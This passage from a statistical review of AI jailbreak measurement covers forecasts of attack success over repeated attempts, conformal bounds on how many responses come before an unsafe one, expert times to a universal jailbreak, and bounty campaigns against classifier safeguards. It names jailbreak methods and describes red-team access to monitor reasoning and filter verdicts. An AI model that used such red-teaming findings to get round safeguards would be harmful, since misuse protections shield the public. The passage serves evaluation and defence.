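| Attack and judge | Fitted α | True ASR@1000 | Naive forecast | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
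| ADV-LLM, trained classifier | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation, trained classifier | 0.37 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation, language model | 0.31 | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1, trained classifier | 0.99 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

Across all 12 combinations, the average error was 1.7 percentage points for the beta forecast and 12.0 for the naive one. In five combinations the true rate was above 98%, which leaves little room for error. In the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points for the beta forecast and 17.2 for the naive one. The beta forecast's largest error was 6.1 points, in the third row. Nine of the 12 beta forecasts were too low and two were too high, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge a tendency to underestimate.

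The values of α also explain why the ranking of two attacks changes with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeds more often than text augmentation on the first attempt, but text augmentation overtakes it at about 15 attempts. The fitted distributions have means of 0.27 for ADV-LLM and 0.15 for text augmentation. ADV-LLM works very often on some prompts and almost never on others, whereas text augmentation has a modest chance of working on more prompts.

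The formula is accurate only if n is much larger than β. For Beta(0.5, 49.5), where the true ASR@100 is 42.6%, it would forecast an ASR of 81.8% at 1,000 attempts, but the correct figure is 78.3%. Feng and colleagues derive a correction for small numbers of attempts that removes this error by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N. In most of their combinations β was below 8, so the correction would have made little difference.

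A tester with a fixed budget must also choose between testing more prompts and making more attempts per prompt. *When More Sampling Hurts* gives the relevant calculation for repeated attempts on the same problem.

Attempts on the same prompt share the same p, so their results are correlated and together give less information about the average p. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) expresses this loss of information as a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ is the correlation. For a beta distribution, ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). With Beta(0.5, 49.5), 100 attempts on each of 159 prompts (15,900 in total) determine the average p only about as well as 5,400 attempts each made on a different prompt.

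Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about α. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, the error in α was smallest with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. On the real data, the split between prompts and attempts per prompt hardly mattered. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.2 points for 159 prompts with 50 attempts each and 2.3 points for 40 prompts with 200 each.

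One can also turn the formula around to ask how many attempts would reach a given success rate:

N = n × ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target))^(1/α)

Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per prompt to forecast how many attempts would bring the attack success rate to 95%. Their forecasts in three cases were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts extend little beyond the data. In longer extrapolations, the exponent 1/α magnifies any error in α. For ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, starting from a success rate of 75.2% at 1,000 attempts, the formula gives about 22 million attempts to reach 95% if α is 0.16, but about 3 million if α is 0.20.

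### Prompts that may never break

The theorem implies that success at very large k depends only on how p is distributed near zero, where the data are weakest. If 1,000 attempts on a prompt all fail, its p is probably below about 0.003, but the data do not show whether it is 0.001, one in a billion or zero. Estimating α from all the prompts, including those that broke quickly, assumes that the same curve describes the hardest ones.

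Feng and colleagues checked whether the beta distribution fits their data. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal, and two failed because they had more prompts that almost never or almost always broke than the distribution predicts. With 159 prompts, passing such a test is weak evidence about the distribution's shape below the smallest measurable p. The fitted α was below 1 in ten of the 12 combinations, which implies an infinite average number of attempts needed for a success, but this too depends on the assumed shape near zero.

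A beta distribution also assumes that every prompt breaks eventually. Some may not, for instance because a filter always blocks the request. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the prompts has p = 0 and the rest follow a beta distribution, so that the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Kazdan and colleagues tested a model of this kind as well. The difficulty is estimating π. Compare Beta(0.5, 49.5) with a benchmark in which 20% of the prompts never break and the rest follow Beta(0.8, 63.2):

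| Attempts | Success rate, every prompt breakable | Success rate, 20% unbreakable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| 1,000 | 78.3% | 71.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.0% | 78.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.3% | 80.0% |

Up to 100 attempts, the two curves never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. The standard error of ASR@100 with 159 prompts is about 4 points, so a difference this small would not be detectable in first-success data capped at 100 attempts. At 10,000 attempts, however, the two forecasts differ by more than 14 points.

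Spending more attempts on the unbroken prompts improves the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half of the problems had p = 0.3 and half were impossible. When every problem got the same number of attempts, the forecast of pass@1000 was too high, because the impossible problems had too few attempts to distinguish them from hard ones. With their rule, nearly all attempts soon went to the impossible problems, and the forecast quickly approached the correct 50%. The data still couldn't establish that these problems were impossible, only that they were unlikely to be solved within 1,000 attempts.

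The false alarms described in the previous section can also make unbreakable prompts appear broken. Feng and colleagues compare their forecasts with the same judge's verdicts, so their error figures do not include these mistakes.

Some limits on a forecast hold whatever the distribution of p, as long as each prompt's p is constant. The success rate can't fall below its value at the cap, and the remaining prompts can't break at a higher rate than they did at the cap, because the hazard of a mixed benchmark never rises. Suppose a very large benchmark follows Beta(0.5, 49.5) up to a cap of 1,000 attempts, where 78.3% of prompts have broken and about 1 in 2,100 of the rest breaks at each attempt. The success rate must then be between 78.3% and 86.5% at 2,000 attempts, and between 78.3% and 99.7% at 10,000. The specific forecast of 93.0% at 10,000 attempts depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

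## Lower bounds on the number of responses before an unsafe one

The forecasts in the previous section depend on an assumed distribution of success probabilities. Davidov and colleagues avoid that assumption by instead predicting, for each prompt, how many responses a model will probably give before its first unsafe one. Their prompts are ordinary requests, not attacks, and an unsafe response takes the place of a successful attack. They call the position of the first unsafe response the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T.

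A 90% lower bound on T is a number L that T should equal or exceed 90% of the time. If p were known, L would be the 10% quantile of the geometric distribution. At any level τ, the quantile is

q_τ = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number

For p = 0.002 and τ = 10%, the bound is 53. There is a 90.1% chance that the first 52 responses are all safe, which puts the first unsafe one at position 53 or later. When p is small, the 90% bound is about 0.105/p, roughly a tenth of the average wait of 1/p responses.

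### Training and calibration

In practice p is unknown, so the researchers train a neural network to predict it from the text of the prompt. They generate 500 responses to each training prompt, without stopping at the first unsafe one, and fit the network to the share that are unsafe. The formula above then converts each predicted p into a quantile. These predictions can be far off, especially for prompts with p well below 1/500, because most such prompts in the training set have no unsafe response among their 500.

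A second step uses a separate set of calibration prompts to correct the predictions. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to adjust a model's predictions until they are right a chosen share of the time. Here, the tester adjusts the quantile level. If the predicted 10% quantiles are too high for 14% of the calibration prompts, the tester switches to a lower level, such as 7%, which lowers the bounds. If they are too high for only 4%, the tester can use a higher level.

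To check a bound of 53, the tester only needs to know whether any of the first 52 responses is unsafe. Even so, checking bounds in the thousands on every prompt would require a lot of sampling. The tester therefore gives each calibration prompt i a cap, equal to its quantile at the highest level under consideration, and randomly selects it for testing with probability π_i. For each selected prompt, the tester samples responses until one is unsafe or the cap is reached.

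Each tested prompt that gave an unsafe response before its bound counts as an error with weight 1/π_i. With n calibration prompts, including those skipped, the estimate is

estimated error at level τ = (sum of the weights 1/π_i of all errors) / n

The weights compensate for the skipped prompts. If the chance of an error on prompt i is e_i, the prompt adds 1/π_i to the sum with probability π_i × e_i. Its average contribution is therefore e_i, the same as if the tester had tested every prompt. The tester then raises the level as far as possible while the estimated error stays at or below the target α, here 10%.

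Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts, and the network predicts p = 0.01 for half of them and p = 0.001 for the rest. The 20% quantiles, which serve as caps, are 23 and 224. Sampling every prompt up to its cap could take 123,500 responses, but the budget is 67,500. The tester therefore tests all 500 riskier prompts, with weight 1, and each safer prompt with probability ½, so with weight 2. If the draw selects 250 of the safer prompts, the results might be:

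| Quantile level | Bounds, riskier and safer prompts | Errors among 500 riskier prompts | Errors among 250 safer prompts | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 and 52 | 48 | 12 | (48 + 2 × 12) / 1,000 = 7.2% |
| 7% | 8 and 73 | 66 | 17 | (66 + 2 × 17) / 1,000 = 10.0% |
| 10% | 11 and 106 | 91 | 25 | (91 + 2 × 25) / 1,000 = 14.1% |

Of these three levels, the tester would choose 7%. Without weights, the error rate would be 11.1% (83 errors among 750 tested prompts), because riskier prompts are over-represented among those tested. Dividing the 83 errors by all 1,000 prompts would give 8.3%, because this treats every skipped prompt as having a correct bound.

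A new prompt gets a lower bound of 8 or 73 responses, depending on the network's prediction. Calculating the bound takes one call to the network and no responses from the language model.

### The guarantee

Let γ be the largest weight. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the bound L(X) for a new prompt X satisfies

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

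A tester who calibrates once can be confident that the bounds hold for nearly the intended share of new prompts. Davidov and colleagues adapted their method from *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022), which contrasts this guarantee with one that also averages over possible calibration data. Under that second guarantee, the bounds from one particular calibration could fail much more often than intended.

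In the example, n = 1,000, γ = 2 and δ = 5%, so the square root is 0.197 and the formula guarantees only 70% coverage. With 20,000 calibration prompts, it guarantees 85.6%. Actual coverage is usually much closer to 90%, because the estimated error in the example has a standard error of only about 1.1 percentage points.

The guarantee holds no matter how p varies between prompts, and even if the network predicts badly, provided the new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Poor predictions make the bounds less informative, for example by setting them unnecessarily low for safe prompts.

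### Caps set in advance

The method comes from medical statistics, where T is a patient's survival time and the cap C is the time when observation ends. A Kaplan–Meier curve describes a whole group of patients, but doctors may want a bound that depends on a patient's characteristics. Candès, Lei and Ren developed such bounds in *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) and applied them to COVID-19 patients.

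A simple approach treats the observed time, the smaller of T and C, as the survival time. The bound is valid, because T is never shorter than the observed time, but it can be far too low. If T and C are independent exponential times and the average cap is a ninth of the average survival time, the bound is a tenth of what it could be. Candès and colleagues prove that no method that stays valid however the caps arise can avoid this loss. To do better, the analyst needs to know how likely a patient with given characteristics was to have a cap of at least a certain length. Medical researchers usually have to estimate these probabilities, but someone testing a language model chooses them and so knows them exactly.

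The main assumption is that, for a given prompt, the cap is independent of T. The tester may choose the cap using the prompt's text or the network's prediction, but not the responses to that prompt. The tester may still stop at the first unsafe response. If the cap is 224 and the first unsafe response comes at position 9, the cap is still 224, and the remaining responses could not change whether an unsafe one came before any given bound.

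Choosing which runs to extend based on their responses biases the estimated error. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 prompts would produce an unsafe response before their bounds. A tester who tests a random half will find about 50 of them and, by giving each a weight of 2, correctly estimate the error at 10%. If the tester instead reads a few responses to every prompt and continues with the half that seem closest to an unsafe response, that half might contain 80 of the 100. The estimate would then be 16%, and the bounds would be unnecessarily low. Abandoning the runs with the most disturbing responses is more dangerous. If reviewers do this and find only 20 of the 100, the estimate is 4%, and the tester will choose bounds that are too high.

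Some testing procedures let the results determine the number of responses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and suggests sampling only until they do. The weights described here would not be valid for data collected this way. The beta models in the previous section can handle such data, but only if their assumed distribution of p is right. A stable estimate can also be misleading when failures are rare. With p = 0.001, 95% of runs of 50 responses contain no failure, so the estimate stays at zero.

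### Dividing the calibration budget

Large weights make the estimated error unstable, because a few rarely tested prompts can dominate it. Davidov and colleagues compare several ways of dividing a budget that averages b responses per prompt.

Their simplest method draws every prompt's cap from the same geometric distribution with mean b. Few of these caps are long enough to check a high bound, so the prompts that get such a cap receive very large weights. A better method sets π_i to b divided by the prompt's cap, or to 1 if the cap is below b. Each prompt then uses at most b responses on average, but prompts with caps below b leave part of the budget unused.

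The optimised method minimises the average weight within the total budget. The solution is to make π_i proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the cap, with a maximum of 1. A prompt with a cap four times as long is therefore half as likely to be tested, although it still receives twice the expected number of responses. In the example, where b is 67.5, the three methods compare as follows:

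| Method | Chance of testing a riskier prompt | Chance of testing a safer prompt | Largest weight | Standard error at the 7% level, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of caps for all prompts | 72% | 3.6% | 28 | 3.2 |
| Equal expected cost, up to b | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Optimised | 100% | 50% | 2 | 1.1 |

Davidov and colleagues also cap all predicted quantiles at M. No bound can then exceed M, and no weight in the second or third method can exceed the larger of M/b and 1. A higher M allows more informative bounds for very safe prompts, but also larger weights, which weaken the guarantee unless the tester increases the budget in proportion.

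### Results on simulated and real prompts

The researchers first simulated 100,000 prompts with known success probabilities, 90% of them between 0.0001 and 0.001 and the rest between 0.000001 and 0.00001. They used 45,000 for calibration, with average budgets from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt. The uncalibrated bounds missed the 90% coverage target. When all prompts had the same distribution of caps, coverage was far too low at small budgets and too high at large ones. Giving each prompt the same expected number of responses brought coverage close to 90% except at small budgets, but coverage varied considerably between repetitions. Adding a ceiling reduced this variation, and the optimised method reduced it further.

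Davidov and colleagues report coverage close to 90% at every budget for the last two methods, but it must be higher at the smallest budget. They set the ceiling at ten times the average budget, so with ten responses per prompt no bound could exceed 100. At the simulated success probabilities, even a bound of 100 for every prompt would hold about 97% of the time. A small budget therefore produces bounds that are safe but much lower than necessary. As the budget grew, the optimised bounds became about as large as those from calibration with unlimited sampling and those calculated from the true probabilities.

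The test on real text used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, received the first half of each sentence and completed it. A classifier called Detoxify scored the result, and a score above 0.5 counted as unsafe. The bounds therefore concern the first response that Detoxify flags, which may be a false alarm.

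Training used half of the sentences and about 25 million responses. Calibration used another fifth, nearly 20,000 sentences, again with average budgets of 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt. The largest of these budgets came to about 24 million responses in total, slightly fewer than training used. The highest possible bound was twice the average budget, so it rose from 20 to 2,400 as the budget increased.

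To measure coverage, the researchers sampled new responses to a separate fifth of the prompts, and they repeated the calibration and measurement five times:

| Method | Coverage, target 90% | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | Too high | Lower than necessary |
| Same distribution of caps for all prompts | Too low at small budgets, with large variation | Matched by the optimised method at large budgets |
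| Optimised | Close to 90% at all budgets, with little variation | Rose with the budget, eventually above the uncalibrated average |

Optimising therefore mainly improved reliability at small budgets. At 1,200 responses per prompt, the optimised calibration took 1.8 hours on four graphics processors, about twice as long as the simplest method. All five repetitions used the same split of prompts into training, calibration and test sets, so the variation between them does not include the effect of choosing different prompts. In the simulation, results were similar across 20 different splits into calibration and test sets.

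### Finite bounds, but only average coverage

The method avoids the infinite expectations of earlier sections because it never divides by a waiting time. If the bound is 53, unsafe responses at positions 1 and 52 each count as one error, whereas 1/N would be 52 times as large for the first as for the second. No error can count for more than γ, so the estimated error always has a finite average. If no calibration prompt produces an unsafe response, the estimated error is zero at every level and the tester uses the highest level considered, but the bounds are still finite because none can exceed M. Quantiles also remain finite when the average wait across prompts is infinite, as in some of the beta models.

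However, these bounds don't give the tester a success rate or a guarantee for any particular prompt. In the worked example, the chosen bounds fail for about 13% of the riskier prompts and 7% of the safer ones, an average of 10%, so a user who sends only riskier prompts would get 87% coverage. The gap can be much larger. If 5% of prompts almost always produce an unsafe response at once, and the network wrongly predicts that they are all safe, nearly all of their bounds will fail, yet overall coverage can still be 90%. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with the highest or lowest bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds hold.

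They also caution that the guarantee may fail for jailbreaks, or if users' requests change over time, because the new prompts would differ from those used for calibration. Bounds calibrated on ordinary sentences do not show how many responses a model would give under attack before an unsafe one.

A guarantee for one prompt requires evidence about that prompt. With ordinary sampling, a tester would need about 1,480 responses to the prompt, all safe, to establish a 90% bound of 53 with 95% confidence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates a single prompt's p with fewer samples by drawing them from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, in which harmful responses are more common, and correcting for the difference. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next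 word or word fragment to search for harmful responses and calculate a lower limit on the prompt's p. Such a limit can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, even if the limit is zero.

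## Expert teams that report the time to a first jailbreak

In some safety tests, a team of experts works without a fixed list of prompts. The team searches for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, and reports how long the search took. This usually gives one waiting time per model.

### The published times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how long its experts take to find a first jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on leading models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier model took ten minutes of expert time, and jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours, an increase that AISI puts at about 40 times.

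In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives several more times to a first jailbreak and calls them a "pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to break for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

Two later figures come from system cards, in which developers describe a model's testing. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop an attack that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, and OpenAI says they often took only hours to develop.

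These times depend on what the testers could see. In the GPT-5.6 tests, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of its policy, and learned immediately how the filters had classified each message. Real attackers have none of this information. OpenAI also reports, in an account of earlier work on biological safeguards, that it switched off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately. A time from such a test may apply to only part of the system that the public uses.

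AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Because every test ended in success, the yes/no results set only a lower limit on the success rate. Only the times to a first jailbreak can show whether some systems are harder to break than others.

### The ratio of two waits

Suppose for now that the risk is constant during each search, with rates λ₁ and λ₂ for the two models and waits T₁ and T₂. Then λ₁T₁ and λ₂T₂ are independent exponential variables, both with mean 1. Let V be the first divided by the second. For a given value y of the second, the first exceeds v × y with probability e^(−vy), and averaging this over all values of y gives

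P(V > v) = 1 / (1 + v)

V therefore exceeds 39 with probability 1/40, and by symmetry it falls below 1/39 with the same probability. Since λ₁/λ₂ equals V × T₂/T₁, the 95% interval for the ratio of the rates runs from T₂/T₁ divided by 39 to T₂/T₁ multiplied by 39.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Observed ratio | 95% interval for the ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours | 42 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
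| Other harmful requests and biological ones, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 0.8 to 1,200 |
| Two providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 0.3 to 390 |

Only the first interval excludes equal rates, and only narrowly. If the two models were equally hard to break, one would still take at least 42 times as long to jailbreak as the other in 4.7% of cases. If the shorter test had taken eleven minutes instead of ten, the interval would have included equal rates.

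Even this result assumes that nobody chose the pair for its large difference. AISI presents the pair as an example of progress and has timed other systems too. If systems were equally hard to jailbreak, the longest time would be at least 42 times the shortest in 10% of groups of three and 48% of groups of ten.

The estimated ratio T₂/T₁ has an infinite expectation because it contains the factor 1/T₁. Swapping the models doesn't help, since T₁/T₂ contains 1/T₂. But the median estimate equals the true ratio, so the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The logarithm of the estimate is unbiased, and its standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about six in the ratio.

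A second independent search on the first model would make the expectation finite. More searches would also narrow the interval quickly. If the observed ratio were still 42, the interval would run from 4.4 to 403 with two searches on each model, and from 11 to 156 with five. The searchers would have to work separately, without knowing each other's results, which is hard to arrange in a small team.

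### Experts do not search at a constant rate

According to Davies, the team in the ten-minute test used a public attack it already knew, so it hardly had to search. If the same people repeated the test from the same starting point, they would probably try that attack early and finish in about ten minutes again. With a constant rate of success, repeated tests would instead take anywhere from seconds to most of an hour. The main uncertainty was whether the known attack would work on this model.

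The second model required a new attack. This is better evidence of improvement than the ratio of 42, because it does not depend on how lucky the experts were with their timing. The ratio compares the time needed to apply a known attack with the time needed to invent one. AISI also names a plausible cause of the improvement: several companies had added layers of protection against biological misuse.

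Within a longer search, the risk could rise or fall. It would rise if experts learned how the safeguards respond and improved their attacks. It would fall if they tried their best ideas first and had only weaker ones left. The Weibull distribution, a standard model in life testing, covers both cases by making the hazard proportional to a power of the time already spent. If both searches follow it with the same power, the factor of 39 changes as follows:

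| Hazard during the search | Factor in place of 39 | 95% interval for an observed ratio of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of time | 1,521 | 0.03 to 64,000 |
| Constant | 39 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| Rises in proportion to time | 6.2 | 6.7 to 262 |

The intervals here are for the ratio of median times, which equals the ratio of the rates if the hazard is constant. One time for each of two models provides more information than the constant-hazard calculation suggests if experts learn steadily, but almost none if they run out of ideas. One time per model isn't enough to tell which is happening.

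Experts also learn between tests. OpenAI says that many of its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques from one model to the next. Davies says that AISI's team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that takes seven hours to break may therefore be more than 42 times as hard to break as one that took a less experienced team ten minutes. The seven-hour model may also take much less time to break in the next test, even if nobody changes it.

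If four experts work separately with the same constant rate of success, the first success takes on average a quarter of the elapsed time one expert would need, but the same total working hours. AISI reports expert effort, which is the right measure in that case. If experts learn as they work, the chance of success also depends on how the hours are divided among them. Suppose each person's hazard rises in proportion to the time that person has spent, and one expert has a 63% chance of success within eight hours. Four experts who work for two hours each, without sharing what they learn, have only a 22% chance.

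OpenAI changed the safeguards after each GPT-5.6 round, and the testers knew more each time, so these rounds are not repeated measurements of one rate either. OpenAI reports that it worked to fix the specific attacks, but that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

A report on a larger campaign can include total effort as well as the time of a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of an Anthropic defence in which separate classifiers monitor conversations with a model and block harmful ones. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for attacks that drew out detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it produced an answer that scored at least half as high as one from a model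 without safeguards.

Against the production version, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The 95% interval depends on how the campaign ended:

| Plan | Expected vulnerabilities in a campaign of this size | Rate per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 0.0253 to 5.57 | 0.013 to 2.8 |
| Stop at the first success | 0.0253 to 3.69 | 0.013 to 1.9 |

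Cunningham and colleagues do not state a stopping rule, but the interval for testing of a fixed length fits better. Their three earlier campaigns clearly did not stop at the first success, since they found 13, 2 and 5 vulnerabilities. The only vulnerability found in the production version took one tester 30 hours, a small part of the total effort. As with the 500 attempts on a single prompt, the choice between the two intervals makes little practical difference.

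The estimate is about 0.5 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts, the lowest of the four versions. With so few finds, however, the intervals overlap:

| Version of the defence | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
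| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

If the first and last versions were equally vulnerable, there would still be a 15% chance that the last accounted for at most one of their 14 combined finds. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the last version is more robust. They show practically no difference between the last two versions.

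These calculations wrongly treat attempts as independent. One tester may send thousands of messages while refining a single idea, and several of the jailbreaks found may use variants of the same idea. If so, the true intervals are wider. An attack counts only if it works on at least six questions, so the rate is also not the chance that a single message succeeds. Between campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers more guidance, so a difference in the rates may not be due to the classifiers.

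Cunningham and colleagues also report that the production version had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. This comparison favours the version with the fewest finds, because the shortest of 13 times is likely to be shorter than a single time. If discovery times had the same distribution for all four versions, the one with a single find would have the longest minimum in 62% of cases. The researchers rely mainly on the rate per attempt because they expect their other measures to depend more on the amount of testing.

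Discovery times also leave out the testers who found nothing. One successful tester reported spending 30 hours, but the whole campaign took about 58 times as much work to produce that one find. Using 30 hours as the average effort per vulnerability would be truncation, the same error as averaging queries over successful attacks only. The estimate from total effort is one vulnerability per 1,736 hours, with a 95% interval from 312 to about 69,000 hours.

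### Campaigns with no success

No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the production version. By that stricter standard, the campaign had no successes, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the rate is zero. An upper limit is more useful. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n attempts all fail, equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

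For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With 198,000 attempts, it gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about one success in 66,000 attempts. The approximation is slightly too high for small n. It gives 3% after 100 failures, when the exact limit is 2.95%, and 30% after ten failures, when the exact limit is 26%.

The same rule works for time, where the upper limit on the rate is three events per total period of observation. For 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, the limit is one per 579 hours. This limit is one-sided, whereas the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval leaves out only 2.5%, so the 3 becomes 3.69, as it does for a tester who stops at the first success.

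An upper limit of this kind gives little assurance about future attempts. If the true rate were at the limit, a second campaign of the same size would find three successes on average and would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

The limit also applies only to similar attackers. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme made 569,000 attempts against the version with a classifier that uses little compute followed by a stronger one, and found no universal jailbreak. The rule of three gives a limit of about one in 190,000. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their success does not contradict the limit, because they were not a random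 sample of the programme's participants.

### Jailbreak times in a safety case

A developer may want to know whether seven hours is long enough to deter misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects such times to an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some threshold. The paper's safety case concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice carry out a long and harmful project.

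The model starts from the chance p(t) that a project succeeds after t hours of work, and from the distribution f(t) of the time that people are willing to spend. With a expected projects per year and expected damage D from each success, the annual risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards enter through E(r), the total time needed to get around them for r requests. If a person could make Q useful requests per hour without safeguards, then

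p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Suppose a project needs 100 requests and would take 200 hours without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards takes another 50 hours, someone needs 250 hours for the same chance of success. Some people give up before then, so the risk falls. To find how much risk the assistant adds, the developer finally subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

Clymer and colleagues estimate E(r) by asking several skilled testers to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and recording how many answers each tester has after each hour. This gives a curve for each tester instead of a single time. Testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds an estimated time penalty for the ban. The developer extends the curves beyond the data, which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

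A simplified version of the model illustrates the case where only one time is observed. Suppose the time people are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 hours, and one universal jailbreak at the start is enough for the whole project. A fixed delay of J hours then multiplies the risk with the assistant by e^(−J/100), regardless of the shape of p(t). If the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of θ hours, the factor becomes 1/(1 + θ/100).

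| Observed times to jailbreak | 95% interval for the average time θ | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One time of 10 minutes | 3 minutes to 6.6 hours | 94% to almost 100% |
| One time of 7 hours | 1.9 to 277 hours | 27% to 98% |
| Ten independent times averaging 7 hours | 4.1 to 15 hours | 87% to 96% |

If the only recorded time to a first jailbreak is seven hours, the safeguards might remove between 2% and 73% of the risk. The best estimate is about 7%, because seven hours is short for an attacker willing to spend 100 hours. Ten such measurements averaging seven hours would rule out a large reduction in risk.

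The risk depends on the spread of jailbreak times as well as their average. If the average were 300 hours, a fixed delay would leave 5% of the risk, but exponentially distributed delays would leave 25%, because some people would succeed early. A developer who enters only the average can therefore seriously underestimate the risk.

Clymer and colleagues aim to overestimate the risk instead, for example by using testers who are more skilled than the novices they represent. AISI likewise expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts' seven hours. But even skilled testers may take a long time through bad luck. To allow for this at 95% confidence, a developer with one observed time should divide it by three, for the same reason as in the rule of three. A developer who observed seven hours would then assume an average of 2.3 hours.

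Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people who want to misuse the model can do so with almost no delay. Clymer and colleagues therefore assume that the developer keeps testing after release and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. It would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days to cause. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

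When testing continues, the rate that matters is how often new universal jailbreaks appear. Suppose one appears in the first six months after release, and each takes a month to fix. If they arrive independently at a constant rate of one per six months, at least one will be unfixed about 15% of the time. But because that rate is estimated from only one jailbreak in a fixed period, the 95% interval for the share of time with an unfixed jailbreak runs from 0.4% to 60%.
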